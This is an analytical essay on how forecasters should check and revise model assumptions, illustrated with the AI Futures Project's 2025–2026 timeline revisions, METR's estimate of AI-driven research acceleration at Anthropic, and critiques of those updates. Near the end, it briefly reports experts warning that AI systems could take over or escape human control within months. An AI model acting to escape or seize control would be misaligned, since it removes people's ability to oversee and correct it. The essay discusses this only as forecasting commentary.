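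There is little evidence that this method works. The Shell story comes from a book on scenario planning, whose author had an incentive to choose a success. Dewar and colleagues admit that following a single plan can't prove the method's value unless a rival plan runs alongside it. They suggest judging the method by whether planners find it useful, but planners might like a method that doesn't improve their results.

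### When is the model wrong?

The Bayesian formula changes the value of a parameter but can't show that the model is wrong. In one of Orloff and Bloom's examples, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then a fairly precise measurement comes in at 6.5. A result that far away should almost never happen if the prior is right. But the formula still moves the mean to 4.5 and reduces the standard deviation, because the revised standard deviation doesn't depend on the measured value.

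The forecaster therefore has to check for surprises separately, by dividing the miss by its expected size:

surprise = (measurement − prior mean)/√(prior variance + measurement variance)

The measurement of 4 months is 2 months below the expected value. With a standard deviation of 1.8 months, that is 1.1 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. A measurement of 12 months would be 3.3 standard deviations above the expected value, which should happen less than one time in a thousand. Such a measurement might be faulty, so the first step is to check it.

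Repeated misses with a pattern are better evidence against the model. Suppose that yearly studies find doubling times of 7, 6, 5 and 4 months, each with a standard error of 0.3. A forecaster who assumes that the doubling time is constant will combine them into an estimate of 5.5 months with a standard deviation of 0.15. That is much too high for the latest year, and more studies like these would only make the forecaster more confident. The model needs a term for change over time. A linear trend would work only briefly, because a doubling time that keeps falling by a month a year would reach zero four years after the latest study.

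A forecast can also miss because of events outside the model. Zarnowitz, in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, notes that the public judges economists by their accuracy, whether the error came from a badly specified model or a wrong assumption about outside events. He thinks economists are arguably mainly responsible for the first. That division of responsibility is fair for a single unforeseeable shock, but if a forecaster blames outside events every few years, and those events always push the outcome in the same direction, leaving them out is a flaw in the model. Koomey (2016), in *My webinar for DOE + EPA today*, goes further and argues that economic systems seldom keep the same structure long enough to allow accurate prediction.

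Changing the model too readily is also a mistake, because a more flexible model nearly always fits past data better. The new model should predict something the old one doesn't, and the forecaster should test that prediction on data that wasn't used to build the model. Until then, it makes sense to keep both. If the forecaster gives the old model an 80% chance of being right and the new one 20%, and the next result is five times as likely under the new model, the odds in favor of the new model go from 20:80 to 100:80, or a 56% chance. This calculation assumes that one of the two is right, so it can't detect that both are wrong.

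### Changes that hide an error

Suppose a city forecasts that a tram line will cost £500 million, but it costs £600 million. If the city then moves £80 million of roadworks into another budget, the reported overrun falls from 20% to 4%. There may be good reasons to redefine the project's cost this way, but a fair comparison uses the same definition for the forecast and the outcome.

Replacing the inputs has a similar effect. Imagine that a ministry forecasts 100,000 heat pump sales, and households buy 150,000. When its analysts rerun the model with the actual price of electricity, they get 130,000. This is useful because it shows that 30,000 of the error came from the assumed price and 20,000 from the rest of the model. But the ministry can't claim that its forecast was only 20,000 out, because it had to guess the price too. A rerun can also expose a lucky forecast. If households had bought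 100,000, the forecast would have looked perfect only because the error in the price and the error in the rest of the model cancelled out.

Official data sometimes change, as British estimates of working hours did. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise*, found large errors in preliminary estimates of US national output. A forecast can therefore look better or worse depending on which edition of the data it is compared with, so forecasters should choose an edition in advance.

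### Keeping a record

A short log of the key parameters is enough to make all of this easier for others to check. Whoever keeps it can follow six rules.

1. Write down the value, its range, the date and who chose it. Say whether it came from a measurement, a calculation or a guess.
2. Define the quantity, and name the data that will settle what its value was.
3. Give the switching value, at which the decision would change.
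4. Say what evidence would change the value, how much allowance to make for bias, and what pattern of misses would make you reconsider the model.
5. When you revise, keep the old entry. Say how much of the change in the forecast came from new evidence, a new model, a new definition or a corrected mistake.
6. Score the original forecast by its original definition, and have someone else do the scoring if possible.

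The first rule is harder to follow than it looks because an assumption can easily pass for a fact. *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes US military doctrine that separates the two. Dewar and colleagues give the example "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which sounds like a fact because the number is so exact, but somebody estimated it from indirect evidence.

For the doubling time, the log might begin with "6 months, standard deviation 1.5, judgement". After the study it would add "5.6 months, standard deviation 1.15, staff survey of 4 months, adjusted by 1 month for expected bias". A reader who thinks the survey was unbiased can redo the calculation, get 4.6 months, and see that the disagreement is entirely about the bias.

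## How have AI forecasters revised their assumptions?

The AI Futures Project has published enough of its assumptions for outsiders to track how they changed between forecasts. It revised its dates four times between December 2025 and November 2026, moving them later once and earlier three times. The most troublesome assumption was how much AI is already speeding up AI research. The group overestimated this speedup in April 2025 and, if METR's later estimate is right, underestimated it in August 2026.

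### From *AI 2027* to the summer of 2026

*AI 2027* describes events moving faster than most of its authors expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI begins to improve itself very quickly, moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario. They kept the 2027 date because he still considered that year the most likely and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s. The essay suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there is about an 80% chance that events go more slowly.

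In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind the scenario and pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, mainly because the old model had assumed too much early speedup from AI. The shift is approximate because the milestone also changed slightly, from the superhuman coder to the automated coder. A month later the group published a post explaining how its forecasts had changed, to correct what it called common misunderstandings.

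Since then the definition of the automated coder has stayed the same, so we can compare the medians directly.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in April, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon currently takes to double. Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's from 5.5 to 4.5. A new version of METR's measurements showed a faster trend than the old version, and the newest AI systems had stayed on that faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

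By a rough estimate, the faster doubling time accounts for about twice as much of the change as the lower target does. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a steady rate, and a working year is 2,048 hours. Reaching three years then takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace. The faster doubling time alone cuts this to 50 months, the lower target alone cuts it to 61, and both together cut it to 44. The group's own model gives shorter waits because it allows progress to accelerate.

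The faster trend was the better supported of the two changes, since it came from measurements and the new target came from an impression. But part of the speedup came from METR's new version of the test rather than from anything new that AI systems had done.

The group also cited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. It noted too that some researchers at AI companies still predicted AI would automate their work sooner than the group expected. The group gave these predictions only a little weight, because many other researchers expected automation to take longer.

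The August update moved the medians about half a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines hadn't changed much, but that better modelling and evidence made them somewhat more confident. They had added the methods based on revenue and coding uplift, and changed the model so that a software improvement takes effect only after a company trains a new system with it. That change made a very fast takeoff less likely.

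Kokotajlo and Lifland were still far from certain about when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo thought there was an 80% chance that it would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, more than ten times as wide, although both men used the same model and had seen the same evidence.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after its publication would take 37 months. In August the group estimated the pace again at 70% to 90%, which would mean 27 to 34 months.

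A score below 100% doesn't show that the authors' forecasts were wrong, because they should have expected such a score if the scenario really was an 80th-percentile fast case.

A single percentage can also hide the parameter that matters most. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that, by the group's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. It said the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores, data centre construction and other figures with little direct connection to what AI can do in the real world. It acknowledged that the leading companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction. A reply, apparently from one of the scenario's authors, said revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

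This is a strong objection because the later events in *AI 2027* come quickly only because AI speeds up its own development. A forecaster who is right about data centres but wrong about this speedup, or uplift, could look accurate for a year or two and then miss the later dates badly. In February, the low uplift suggested that the scenario was further behind than the 65% figure implied. By November, a related measure suggested that it was no longer behind.

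### METR's estimate, and how much of it outsiders can check

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI systems about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Before the investigation, METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and depend on growth in computing power. Most staff who worked on the assessment came to believe that the pace had doubled, but they still disagreed about the evidence.

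METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Adding systems from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic might tune its systems to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

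METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. To get the speedup due to AI alone, we can use

speedup due to AI = 1 + share × (total speedup − 1)

| Total speedup | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The top and bottom rows use figures that METR said would not surprise it. The AI Futures Project uses 1.7, which is close to the middle figure in the right-hand column. But METR was confident only that AI had probably caused more than half of the acceleration, so the figures in the left-hand column are also possible.

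Anthropic's own statements sounded more cautious. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In September it still found no sustained doubling caused by AI. METR's central estimate is consistent with this, because the overall pace can double without AI alone having doubled it. If AI causes 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI's contribution amounted to a doubling.

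But the public wording left out how close to 2 the company's estimate was. According to Brinsa, a private version of the August report put the central estimate just below 2. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true value could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Someone who read only the public version might reasonably have used 1.5 in a model.

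METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July systems posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the report did not necessarily understate the immediate danger. But METR thought the systems might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

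Very little of this can be checked from outside. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even the benchmark estimate depends partly on private data. The Indian Express describes three unreleased systems that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had itself reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased systems, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). (This 1.7 is the total acceleration, and has nothing to do with the 1.7 for AI's share.)

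The unreleased systems affect both the exact figure and the interpretation of the trend. Based on the public systems alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and then continued at its previous rate. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased systems rule this out, but outsiders can't test those systems to check his claim.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His reason may be good, but outsiders still have to take the estimate on trust, though this is easier because METR took no payment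 for the work.

### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues published their response on 10 November, five days after METR's report. They wrote it quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

This time they mainly forecast a different milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches it, roughly, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. This is harder than automating coding, so comparing the new date with the earlier table would be misleading. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 looks like almost no change from Kokotajlo's August median of November 2027, but that median was for the automated coder. For the superhuman researcher, he had given a 50% chance of arrival before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

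Lifland and colleagues now all think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason they revised their forecasts.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research ("research taste") | July or September 2027 |
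| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The similar dates are weaker evidence than they look, because several of the methods extend the same recent trends at one company. But the extrapolations mostly leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, which would make their dates too late. The method that relies on staff judging their own productivity gives the latest date in the table, so exaggerated survey answers can't explain why the other dates are early.

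For the last method, the group ran the August model many times and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. It then looked at when those runs produced a superhuman researcher. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs reached a speedup of at least 1.7 by that date.

The group then also required the speedup to have been 1.2 in May. This moved the date later because, in most of the runs that reached 1.7, the speedup was growing even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

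A result this unlikely under the model could mean that its parameters were wrong, its structure was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. Keeping only the matching runs adjusts the parameters but assumes that the structure and the estimate are both right. The group also looked at changes to the model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

We can see how much the reliability of the estimate matters with some invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 4% chance that AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times. If it was, METR had an 80% chance of saying so, and if it wasn't, METR had a 10% chance of saying so by mistake. After reading the report, the forecaster should think the chance is

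(0.04 × 0.8)/(0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

The 25% probability is six times the original figure, but the odds are still three to one against. The February 2027 date depends on treating that probability as a certainty.

The group might reply that the 4% came from the model, and that a sensible person would have allowed for the model being wrong. That is fair, and it changes the result a lot. The same calculation gives 59% if it starts from 15% instead of 4%. But if the model needed that allowance, nobody should have put much trust in the 4% in August.

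### Did they revise too late, or too much?

Mowshowitz makes both criticisms. He argues that anyone who changed their mind a lot in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that their research was speeding up. He notes that Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before METR's report. Yet Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either.

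A big revision doesn't prove that someone made a mistake. People who give many unrelated events a 4% chance should see about one in 25 of them happen. But the criticism of the AI Futures Project is partly fair, because in April it knew what company researchers were predicting and chose to give those predictions little weight.

The forecasters' choice was reasonable at the time, because AI companies can gain from making their products look powerful and earlier staff surveys had been poor evidence. METR was an independent group with access to internal data, so its agreement was much stronger evidence than another company statement. The forecasters should probably give the next such statement more weight, since an outside review has now supported the general direction of the earlier ones.

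In a later post, Mowshowitz also worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore fairly small. A forecaster can react too slowly for months and then overreact.

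METR had estimated only how quickly AI was improving at well-specified tasks, but some reactions went much further, to whether people could keep control of it. Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

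In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a model that made its best-known scenario look too fast. The group also wants a pause in AI development, and later dates make urgent action harder to argue for, so its record gives sceptics little reason to suspect it of preferring early dates.

### Panels and public forecasts

The evidence from other forecasters is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of AI experts and superforecasters, found that the experts had underestimated progress on benchmarks. But on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, some median dates for the arrival of advanced AI have moved later.

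These two findings don't necessarily conflict. An AI system can beat expectations on a test while a milestone that requires much more than passing tests still looks far away. The questions also define advanced AI differently, so a Metaculus date for general AI can't be compared with a date for the automated coder.

Median dates also tend to move later even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks at the start of 2026 that a milestone is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years. The median is the end of 2030. If two years pass without the milestone and nothing else changes, those years are ruled out, eight equally likely years remain, and the median moves a year later, to the end of 2031.

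A revision to an earlier date is therefore more informative than an equally large revision to a later one. A forecaster needs positive evidence to move a median earlier, and Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder about two years earlier in under nine months. The passage of time can't explain that change, but we should still ask how good the evidence was.

### Which way do the errors run?

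The April 2025 model assumed too much early help from AI, which made its dates too early. The August 2026 model seems to have assumed too little. The revisions therefore don't show a simple bias toward early or late dates. Both errors concern the same parameter, so the group may have overcorrected.

The group may instead have started with the right value for AI's speedup but underestimated how fast it would grow. If the speedup was about 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, a low value could have been right in December 2025 and out of date a year later. The part above 1 would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. A forecaster who responded only by raising today's value would still underestimate future growth.

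The pattern is clearer when we separate forecasts of test results from forecasts of usefulness. Forecasters have often underestimated test results, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts did. Cotra's 2020 model also assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while later estimates put the figure nearer 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of about 4, and 200% a year to a factor of 243.

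For a while, forecasters overestimated how useful AI would be. In METR's 2025 trial, economists, AI experts and the participating programmers all expected AI to save time, but it slowed the programmers down. *AI 2027* predicted far more uplift than its authors found when they graded the forecast.

The November estimate that AI is helping real research more than expected may be only an apparent exception. METR measured the acceleration mainly with benchmarks and then had to judge how much of it AI had caused. The surprising benchmark scores fit the older pattern, and the conclusion about usefulness rests on interviews, surveys and evidence that Anthropic removed. Both patterns could still hold if the speedup is real but smaller outside well-specified tasks.

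There are also too few revisions to say much about the group itself. It has now moved its dates earlier three times in a row, but a run that short could easily be chance.

The new forecast may also be hard to score, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the group could say that its assumption failed, and its critics could say the companies never really slowed down. It would help to define a substantial slowdown now, for example as a pause of a certain length at a certain number of companies.

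Even with a clear condition, one result won't settle the argument. Suppose the group puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at 60% and a sceptic puts it at 10%. If one arrives, the evidence favours the group by six to one. If none does, the evidence favours the sceptic by only 90 to 40, or a little over two to one.
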